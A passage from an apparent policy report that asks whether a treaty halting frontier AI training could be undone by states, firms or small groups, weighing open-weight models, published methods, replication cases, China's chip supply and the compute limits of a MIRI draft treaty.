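These omissions hardly matter to someone who wants to use the model, matter only moderately to someone who wants to improve it a little, and matter most to someone who wants to go well beyond it. A developer who needs a much larger network usually starts again from random numbers, and the old weights cannot replace the data and code needed to train it. The third premise, that published work contains most of what a rebuilder needs to know, is therefore weak when applied to the weights.

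### Why a released model keeps getting better

People can get more out of a released model without changing its files, for example by letting it work for longer. Language models read and write text in small units called tokens, and a larger budget of tokens lets a model try more approaches and check its results. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes tests in which OpenAI's hosted model GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. When the testers repeated its failed attempts with a budget of 10 million tokens, without retraining the model, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. Part of that gain may come from the second chance, since they repeated only the failures.

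Better software around a model has a similar effect. It can let the model run programs, keep notes and recover from errors. Cloutier and colleagues credit much of Anthropic's success to such software, and programmers can also write it for an open-weight model years after its release. AISI says its tests probably slightly underestimate what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to optimise their performance.

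Further training can produce larger gains. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3, released about two months after GLM-5.2, "uses the same base model as GLM-5.2" and that every gain came from post-training. Hosted models improve in the same way. In AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before.

Models already in circulation could therefore still improve after a halt, though how much is uncertain. The examples come from a period when well-funded companies were competing to improve them and new data and methods arrived every month. Under a halt, there would be less new data and fewer new methods. DeepSeek's additions to V3 also took about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, nine times what the MIRI draft allows for further training of old models. That rule would not cover better software or longer working time, because neither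 involves training.

### Models that a treaty would forbid anyone to make

Several widely available models were trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit on new training runs. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute and, calculated from those estimates, how long 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could go unmonitored, would take to perform that many operations.

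| Open-weight model | Developer and date | Training compute | Multiple of the limit | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | Meta, July 2024 | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 | 2.4 years |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | DeepSeek, May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 | 8 years |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.9 | 10 years |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.8 | 11 years |
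| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta, July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 38 | 75 years |

The treaty would forbid training models that anyone can already download in an afternoon, even one as small as Llama 3.1-8B, which runs on a good laptop. Secretly training an equivalent of R1 on 16 chips would take eight years, and R1 is already free to download.

The limit can still serve its purpose, which is to stop people from making new models that are more capable than the existing ones, because having R1 does not help anyone evade inspectors while training a successor. But the limit applies to training, and it is a poor guide to how capable models are. Llama 3.1-405B took almost ten times as much compute as R1 and scores about 12 points lower on Epoch's index. A government would be badly mistaken to treat 10^24 FLOP as a measure of how capable the world's AI would be under the treaty.

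No agreement can therefore push the world's AI capability below that of the best open-weight model on the day of a halt, although bans and limits on hardware could reduce the number of people who use that model. It will be a good deal less capable than frontier models, particularly if one counts unreleased ones, but this minimum may rise slowly after the halt as people find better ways to use what they have.

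Every stronger release before a halt raises the minimum capability available to a rebuilder, and even a day's delay in starting the halt can matter. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. If an agreement had taken effect a day earlier, the company could still have kept them private.

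## How much of the know-how is in published papers and code

A model's weights reveal little about how its developer produced them, so someone who wants to build a successor has to learn that elsewhere, most obviously from research papers and published code. If these contain most of what a rebuilder needs to know, the third premise could still be right.

The published literature is large. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, lists dozens of methods and the papers that introduced them. The methods range from network design to ways of running a finished model more efficiently.

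### What a reader can learn

Researchers at Google described the transformer, the design behind most leading models, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer computes three lists of numbers for each token of text: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the results into percentages, and mixes the values in those proportions. In "the server stopped because it had overheated", the word "it" should draw mostly on "server". The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of each key, and softmax produces the percentages.

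Earlier networks mostly read one word after another. A transformer can process a whole passage at once during training, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. The Google team trained its larger model in three and a half days on eight chips and published the code.

A developer also has to decide how large to make the network and how much text to train it on. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula for this in 2022:

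L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The researchers estimated the constants from more than 400 training runs. A run takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so anyone can calculate the best model size and amount of text for a given computing budget. The best ratio is about 20 tokens per weight. With 10^24 operations, that means training a model of about 90 billion weights on 1.8 trillion tokens.

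Published results can be wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues checked this formula in 2024 and found that one of the paper's three estimates did not fit its own data. They had to reconstruct the data from a chart because DeepMind had not released it.

DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is used in a later stage of training. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The model writes several answers to a question that a program can mark, and the program scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

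Suppose the model gets two answers out of eight right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Subtracting the average score (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.43) gives +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight are right, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A developer therefore needs questions of suitable difficulty, and DeepSeek did not publish the ones it used for its reasoning model R1.

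DeepSeek used GRPO to raise a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University then tried the method on a smaller model and got 30%, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reported from the same starting point. They found four changes that raised the score to 50%, and published them with their code and training questions in March 2025, two months after R1 came out. DeepSeek's paper had left out important details, but a skilled team with enough chips soon exceeded its result without them.

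The most complete public recipe of this kind is probably Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit, released in November 2025. The institute published the training text, the code, the exercises for the later stages, and copies of the model from various points during training. The larger version has 32 billion weights, and training it took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or roughly $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. By the rule above, that training run slightly exceeds the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

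According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while using a sixth as many tokens. Distillation contributed to this result, so the recipe depends partly on other developers' models.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can also replace some of the material that developers withhold. A rebuilder without DeepSeek's exercises can still download R1 and have it write new ones. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's answers. The one with 32 billion weights scored 94.3% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 97.3% for R1. The smallest did much worse, especially on harder problems.

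### Models that outsiders have rebuilt

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first withheld the largest version because it worried about misuse. That August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released a model of the same size. They worked from OpenAI's paper, gathered their own training text from web pages linked on Reddit, and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Withholding the largest version therefore delayed the public release of a model that size by six months at most. OpenAI published its own weights in November.

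Reproducing GPT-2 has since become very cheap. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimates that the original training run cost about $43,000. In 2024 he reproduced the model for $672. In January 2026 he used his public program nanochat to train a model that matched GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests for about $73, and later improvements cut that to about $48. The improved run takes two hours on eight H100s, which is half the size of the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored.

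Better chips and lower rental prices account for some of this roughly 900-fold fall, and better public knowledge for much of the rest. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public recipes and public text datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. The newer datasets cut the compute required for a given score by a factor of 12 and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7, for a combined factor of about 44. Their tests differ from Karpathy's, so the two sets of figures can't be compared exactly, but the public record has clearly become much more useful to someone with a small budget.

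This doesn't prove that the same person could rebuild a frontier model. A nanochat run uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that the MIRI draft would allow. Patel and Han point out that much research on model design since 2019 has gone into making larger amounts of compute usable at all. As runs grow, training becomes unstable, and chips run out of memory or sit idle until data arrives. Some solutions to these problems are public and others are not, but someone who rebuilds GPT-2 on eight chips hardly needs them.

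GPT-2 is also a fixed target, and followers eventually reach fixed targets. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending on training grows exponentially with one whose spending stays constant. It proves that the gap between them shrinks to zero in the long run on any measure with a maximum, such as a test scored from 0 to 100, but can persist forever on open-ended measures, such as how long a task a model can complete. A halt would turn the frontier into a fixed target, which favours the rebuilder. But the proof assumes that both developers benefit equally from better algorithms, which is realistic only if the algorithms are published or leak.

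Two other cases involved models that were at the frontier when others copied them. In late 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a competition to predict the shapes of proteins by a wide margin. DeepMind at first gave only an outline of its methods, but Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing the model within seven months. The team, David Baker's group at the University of Washington, had worked on protein structure for decades and was one of the strongest in the field. Its program was somewhat less accurate than AlphaFold 2.

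OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and hid the model's reasoning from users. Within months, several other companies had reasoning models of their own, and some of them used several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. It had described GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it used to train R1, almost a year earlier, so one of the main ingredients was already public before OpenAI released o1.

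Epoch AI suspects there may be a "four minute mile" effect, in which one company shows that something is possible and its rivals then know that their effort will not be wasted. That knowledge would also survive a halt, because everyone who used today's hosted models would remember what the models could do.

The copying took longer than the release dates suggest. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck and Anders date the work behind o1 to November 2023 at the latest, ten months before its release. Measured from that date, DeepSeek was at least fourteen months behind. If OpenAI had never released o1, others might have taken even longer.

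Almost everyone in these cases was already an expert. That supports the weak reading of the argument, that several states could rebuild something close to frontier AI. The case of the two Brown graduates comes closest to supporting the strong reading, but the model they rebuilt was tiny by today's standards.

Followers also still run many experiments. Epoch AI finds that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. If papers explained everything, a company that was mainly catching up would need far fewer experiments, though some of these presumably aim at new discoveries.

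### What companies keep to themselves

Outsiders cannot count the methods that companies have not published. The RAND list contains only public papers, because secret ones could not be cited. RAND also explains why some secrets last longer than others. Rivals can guess some techniques by watching a product, as happened with reasoning models, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign. The advantage from an innovation can last anywhere from weeks to years.

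A technique's value also has little to do with how hard it is to steal. Participants in a RAND workshop observed that an idea as important as the transformer could leak through a conversation at a party. A training system that needs tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to pass on, and the tacit knowledge of experienced people is even harder.

Buck, writing with Anders for the AI safety group Redwood Research, guesses that access to an AI company's private information would be about as useful as knowing everything that he, as an outsider, will know 2.5 months from now. Company employees he asked gave a similar median answer.

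The estimate of 2.5 months is probably too low for a rebuilder. It concerns information that helps make AI safe, and Buck considers algorithms the least important part of that. He also talks regularly to people inside the companies and hears the rumours, which a rebuilder in an isolated state would not. And understanding what a company has done takes less knowledge than being able to do it. Still, Buck thinks companies "don't have that much secret sauce", because open-weight models are not far behind. But the two authors add in a footnote that distillation probably makes these models look closer to the frontier than the methods behind them are.

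Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, approach the question statistically. They collected the benchmark scores and training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted this equation:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder

Here y is a model's score as a fraction. The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the company term captures how much better or worse one developer's models do than expected from their compute and date. A model that scored 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute. Dividing a company's term by 0.79 and raising 10 to that power gives how many times more efficiently the company uses compute than a typical small developer. The result is 2.3 for DeepSeek and 60.5 for Microsoft.

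Mertens and colleagues find that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, and that company-specific methods explain 14 to 18% of the differences across all models. But the share attributed to compute includes some know-how, because a company can only use a thousand times more compute on a model if it has learned how to run training at that scale. So although the figures suggest that a rebuilder with enough chips could do without the companies' secrets, which would support the third premise, they understate how much know-how matters.

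Methods matter much more for small models than for large ones. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest benchmark score fell 50-fold in about two years, and company-specific methods contributed about as much to that fall as shared progress. Someone rebuilding AI while hiding from inspectors would have little compute and would therefore depend heavily on methods. This evidence suggests that about half the benefit of those methods comes from ones specific to particular companies.

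However, a method that belongs to one company is not necessarily secret. Microsoft and Nvidia have the largest estimated advantages in the study, and both publish many models and papers. The margins of error for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose secrets matter most here, are so wide that either company's advantage could be zero or enormous. The study also leaves out reasoning models, and its data end in March 2025.

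### Whether the unpublished share is growing

OpenAI's chief scientist published new evidence on this in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of each of the company's models after pre-training, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. As *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

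Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. From 2022 until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigns to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. The 2022 formula predicts slower progress as the loss nears its minimum, unless developers greatly increase their compute or improve their methods.

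If better methods are responsible, OpenAI has quickly discovered a lot that isn't public. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer idea of where OpenAI stands, but no one can use them to work out how to get there.

One less dramatic explanation comes from gw (2026), who argues in a comment on the forum LessWrong (*gw's Shortform*) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. That is consistent with gw's explanation. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate better methods from bigger runs.

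Broader measures of capability show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a later METR note. METR's researchers suggest, only as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how well they use extra output tokens.

Pre-training is also only part of the know-how. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch's index. Lorica (2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Ivanov (*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*) finds that open-weight reasoning models with the same pre-training loss still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. Basic methods for training after pre-training are public, largely thanks to DeepSeek, so the loss record could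 exaggerate how much of the know-how is secret.

Anthropic evidently believes that it has know-how worth protecting. In the autumn of 2026 it let METR examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A month later Anthropic did publish its own loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that AI companies rarely share this kind of data.

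A small company can also get well ahead of the public recipes. The American startup Magic matched the pre-trained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for around $500,000. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) puts the compute at roughly half of GPT-3's, or about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If 16 H100s had enough memory for the job, they could perform that many operations in under four months. Magic's success suggests that outsiders can find large improvements without access to the leading companies' secrets. It also means that someone who followed DeepSeek's published methods would use far more compute than necessary.

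The unpublished share of the know-how is probably growing, but nobody outside the companies can measure it. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones shows no clear trend, though one might expect growing secrecy to widen it. Distillation could be hiding the change, because a follower can train on a model's outputs and copy what it does without learning how its developer made it. If a halt also shut off hosted models, followers could no longer do this and would have to rely on their own know-how.

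### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the US government tested whether public knowledge was enough to design an atomic bomb. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, hired physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb that would give a small country real influence over its neighbours. The test was called the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country might be next to acquire a bomb.

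David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work in May 1964. Pipkorn left, and Robert Selden took his place. They could use libraries and computers but no secret documents. When they wanted to test a component, they described the experiment in detail, and Livermore's specialists told them what the result would have been.

They chose to compress plutonium with explosives, as in the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. They rejected the simplest design, which fires one piece of uranium into another, partly because it seemed too easy. By the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory's experts considered credible, with an explosive power comparable to that of the Hiroshima bomb.

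Public knowledge was therefore enough for the design, at least for people with doctorates in physics. But the specialists' answers gave them reliable experimental results without running any tests, while a real country would have had to build test sites and make its own mistakes. The design they were aiming for was also twenty years old. Livermore was designing hydrogen bombs by then, and the experiment did not show that outsiders could have caught up with that work using public sources alone.

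People have passed a similar test with older AI models, using published research that gave them more than the physicists had. Olmo 3 comes with working code and data, so someone with the right computers can start training without first having to build a machine from drawings. No outsider has a comparable recipe for today's frontier models, and the work on GRPO suggests that a rebuilder would have to fill many gaps by experiment.

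The physicists only had to produce a design. To build the weapon, a country would also have needed a reactor to make plutonium, a plant to extract it, and people who could shape the metal and the explosives precisely enough. Similarly, someone rebuilding advanced AI would still need chips to train a model and engineers who could keep the training run going, even if they had every AI paper ever written.

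## Whether anyone with the knowledge has the computing power and people

The fourth premise is that a rebuilder can also get the chips and the people, and needs fewer chips as methods improve. This is partly true, but it depends on who is rebuilding. Chinese companies with tens of thousands of chips have stayed within months of the frontier, while someone with 16 chips would need many years to repeat a single training run from 2025.

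### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

In April 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, asked whether companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A company that far behind can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the leaders' outputs. Ho points out that these approaches narrow the gap only if they help the poorer company more than the richer one. A technique that halves everyone's costs, for example, doesn't narrow it.

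Ho doubts that poorer companies have an advantage in inventing new methods. A shortage of chips pushes them toward efficient designs, and they lose less money when a risky idea fails. But they need compute to find out whether an idea still works at a large scale, and the leading companies can pay more for talent. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek.

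Copying a method takes fewer resources than inventing one, but the leading companies also learn from others. They read academic papers and can study every open-weight model, and researchers move in both directions between small and large laboratories. Ho has heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning models within about two weeks of their announcement. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day it appeared might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader made further progress.

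Distillation helps followers more clearly. It needs little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. If Anthropic's accusations are right, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude models. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) adds that American servers generate this data, which frees Chinese developers' own chips for other uses, and that once one developer has improved its model this way, the others can distil from that model. Ho guesses that distillation can make up for having several times less compute, but not ten times less.

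AI is growing so fast that even a large gap in compute can amount to a short lag, which could explain why the followers are only three to ten months behind. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts the growth in the world's capacity at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Suppose a follower's compute grows at that rate and its methods also become three times as efficient each year. Its effective compute then grows about tenfold a year, so a tenfold gap is a lag of one year. If distillation makes up for a factor of three or four, the remaining lag is five or six months, which is within the measured range.

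Test scores also make a gap in compute look small. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, if a leading developer's model gets 10% of the answers wrong, another developer using the same methods and a tenth of the compute would get about 14% wrong.

These rough calculations suggest that Ho's argument and the short lags are compatible. They also show how much the followers depend on a growing supply of chips, improving methods and a stronger model to learn from. A halt could take away all three. But the frontier would also stop advancing, so a rebuilder with fewer chips could catch up by training for longer. With a tenth of the compute, a training run that took the leader three months would take two and a half years.

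### China's shortage of chips

China is the best place to look for evidence that compute matters on its own. Its companies have money, excellent engineers and most of the public knowledge, but American export controls limit the chips they can buy.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in the country. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its computing power from satellite images. Cottier and Bye identified the rooftop cooling units and worked out how much heat these could remove, to estimate how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips were inside. They estimate that the data centre has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

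That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the cost of the site so far at $6.4 billion and projects that it will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

Chinese factories cannot quickly make up the difference. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. One obstacle is the supply of the special fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

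The software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Chinese developers used Western hardware for over 90% of 130 language models from 2017 to 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

Many Chinese AI companies rent computing power abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s. By Cottier and Bye's conversion, those chips equal about 37,500 H100s, or nearly half of Horinger's computing power. All this was legal at the time. But since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences when overseas data centres supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips.

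Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The company was already short of chips in July, when it stopped accepting new subscribers to Kimi K3, according to Shen's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (2026). That shortage affected its ability to serve customers, but not necessarily its ability to train models.

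Its rival Z.ai is late with GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One of the newspaper's sources blames this partly on better safeguards against distillation, and says the new rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an older model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size. If so, better methods have made up for some of the shortage of chips.

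The Moonshot figure is a forecast from anonymous sources, and the rule is too new to show its full effect. Still, the figure fits Ho's argument well. Moonshot knows how to build a model close to the frontier, but expects to take about twice as long with fewer chips. That delay is a serious handicap in a race, but it might matter little to a rebuilder with years to spare.

China may not need as many chips as the United States. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, compares the competition over chips to nuclear deterrence, in which a country needs enough weapons but not as many as its rival. It argues that China has enough chips to match the scale of leading American training runs, which used about 100,000 chips at the time. It projects that a frontier model will require millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue, which would make it much harder for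 China to keep up. A halt would stop that growth, so the number of chips needed would stay where it was when the halt began.

### What 16 chips can do

The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored would need 16 years to repeat DeepSeek-R1's training run with the 16-bit numbers that developers commonly use in training. This assumes that the chips run at half of their peak speed, which is about 2.5 × 10^23 operations a year. With 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for much of the run, they could do it in eight years.

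Even this estimate overstates what the small cluster could do. Standard training methods keep around 16 bytes in memory for every weight, or nearly 11 terabytes for R1's 671 billion weights. Sixteen H100s have only 1.28 terabytes. The owner would have to keep most of the data in slower memory, and the chips would be idle much of the time while it loaded.

If methods are improving quickly, delaying a 16-year training run can get it finished sooner. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a run that starts after t years takes 16/3^t years. The quickest plan is then to wait 2.6 years and train for 11 months, which produces a finished model after three and a half years instead of 16. If research stops on the day of the halt, the run takes 16 years whenever it begins, so there is no benefit in waiting.

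The same arithmetic makes inspection harder. Scher and colleagues point out that governments would have to cut the size of the clusters they monitor by two-thirds each year to keep the same limit on what people can build. After two and a half years, a single H100 could do what 16 do now. They fear that ordinary home computers would eventually be enough, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

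### How fast methods improve

The threefold figure is now rather old. Ho and several colleagues published it in 2024, using language models from 2012 to 2023. Other estimates vary widely, and they give very different waiting times:

| Fall in required compute | Where the figure comes from | Wait until a one-year run is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | Research stops | Never enough |
| 1.9-fold a year | Patel and Han's tests of public recipes and data on small models | 4.4 years |
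| Threefold a year | Ho and colleagues | 2.5 years |
| Tenfold a year | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.2 years |
| Sixtyfold a year | Highest estimate that Barnett cites | 8 months |

The second row, which spreads Patel and Han's 44-fold improvement over six years, is probably the most relevant to someone with few chips and no access to company secrets.

Such a person would also miss the gains that appear only in large training runs, and these may be most of the total. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, starts from an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team tested important innovations on small models and added what other researchers had measured. Together these accounted for less than a hundredfold improvement, and most of the rest depended on scale.

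Suppose a method halves the compute needed for a training run of 10^20 FLOP, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. It would then cut the compute needed for a run of 10^24 FLOP by a factor of 32. A company with a huge data centre would report a great advance, but the method would be much less useful to someone with a few chips.

However, Magic's training run reportedly used unusually little compute, which suggests that some gains don't require scale. The reported figure leaves out the experiments Magic must have run to find its methods. But if Magic published those methods, others could skip most of the experiments, and the waiting times in the table would be much less reassuring.

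### Running a model and making one

Even running the largest open-weight models takes more hardware than a small group is likely to have. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes 18 of them, two more than the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. Running it takes additional memory.

The limit would make K3 inconvenient but not impossible to run in secret. The draft measures a cluster by its computing capacity. Nvidia's H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has more memory, at 141 gigabytes, so 16 H200s could hold K3 easily. An owner could also compress the model further, or keep part of it in ordinary computer memory and accept slower answers. Retraining all of its weights would take much more memory, about 45 terabytes at 16 bytes per weight, or the memory of 560 H100s.

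Less demanding users don't need K3. Epoch AI found that models that run on consumer graphics cards trail the frontier by a year or less. This is perhaps the best evidence for the fourth premise, because it suggests that anyone with a good gaming computer can soon run models as capable as those only the leading companies had before.

A model that runs on a home computer has usually been trained in a large data centre. Developers improve small models by training them on far more text than they would if they only wanted to use training compute efficiently. Epoch AI finds that recent open-weight models use 20 times as much data per weight as DeepMind's 2022 formula recommends, and that the ratio of data to weights has roughly tripled each year. Under that formula, training a model with 8 billion weights would take less than 10^22 FLOP. Meta used 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train Llama 3.1-8B, over a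 hundred times as much.

After a halt, small models would keep approaching the old frontier only if somebody with enough chips kept training new ones. Even then, they could probably get only so close. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than the one it learned from could keep the same broad range of abilities.

### The people

Training a model takes skilled people as well as chips, and most states would currently struggle to recruit any of the few people who could contribute to frontier research. These researchers earn very high salaries, and Ho notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

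A halt could make recruitment easier, because the leading companies would no longer need so many people to build bigger models. Governments faced a similar problem when the Soviet Union collapsed and its weapons scientists were suddenly poor. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid these scientists to do civilian research, so they would be less tempted to work for other states. The MIRI draft proposes interviewing researchers and supporting whistleblowers. These measures might reveal a secret project, but they would not give anyone a reason to turn down a good offer to join one.

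AI models can do some of the work, so a rebuilder needs fewer people. In April 2026 Ho thought the resulting speed-up to research was noticeable at most, and expected it to grow within a few years. But running many copies of a strong model takes chips. A government with a large data centre and few experts could benefit a great deal, while a group with 16 chips would have to choose between running AI models as researchers and doing the training run.

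### Which actors could rebuild

Possible rebuilders differ enormously in computing power. The times below assume that all of a rebuilder's chips work on a single training run, using 16-bit numbers at half of peak speed. Real projects would take longer, especially on Huawei's chips, and would need more compute for experiments.

| Computing power | H100-equivalents | Run the size of R1 | Run 100 times as large |
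|---|---|---|---|
| Largest unmonitored cluster in the MIRI draft | 16 | 16 years | 1,600 years |
| Cluster that trained Olmo 3 | 1,024 | 3 months | 25 years |
| Tencent's rented B200s | 37,500 | 2.5 days | 8 months |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 27 hours | 4 months |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 2 hours | 8 days |

The last column is the better guide, because a rebuilder would have little reason to repeat R1.

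According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else in AI development. Either could rebuild advanced AI if its data centres survived the halt and nobody stopped it. China would need longer, but a site with 7% of the largest data centre's capacity could still complete a very large training run in months.

Some other states with data centres have a lot of hardware on their territory but little control over it. American companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's computing power for five to seven years. A government could seize the data centres, but it would then have to find engineers and do without replacement chips. France could find engineers more easily, since Mistral AI has attracted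 researchers from OpenAI. A few such states could probably rebuild AI well behind the frontier, and perhaps more advanced AI if they pooled their chips.

**Firms.** The largest companies have more computing power than most governments. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital costs in 2025, while Alibaba plans to spend more than $53 billion over three years. Far smaller firms could afford a training run the size of R1's, since three months on 1,024 H100s costs about $4.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. But a company needs a building, a power supply and usually a cloud provider, all of which its government can find. Firms therefore add to their governments' capacity to rebuild advanced AI, but they would have trouble rebuilding it against a government's wishes.

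A terrorist organisation or a few determined engineers could run and adapt existing models, but at present they could not train a successor to the best ones. They might hide several clusters and connect them over the internet. Ten clusters of 16 H100s each would cost about $5 million and would need more than a year and a half to complete a training run the size of R1's, even if the slow connections caused no delay.

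The evidence therefore supports the claim that several states could rebuild advanced AI after a halt, but contradicts the claim that practically anyone could. Whether a small group could do it depends heavily on whether research continues. If methods kept improving threefold a year, two and a half years of progress would help the group as much as buying 16 times as many chips, and it would pay nothing for this if others published the new methods.

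## What withholding new papers and weights can still change

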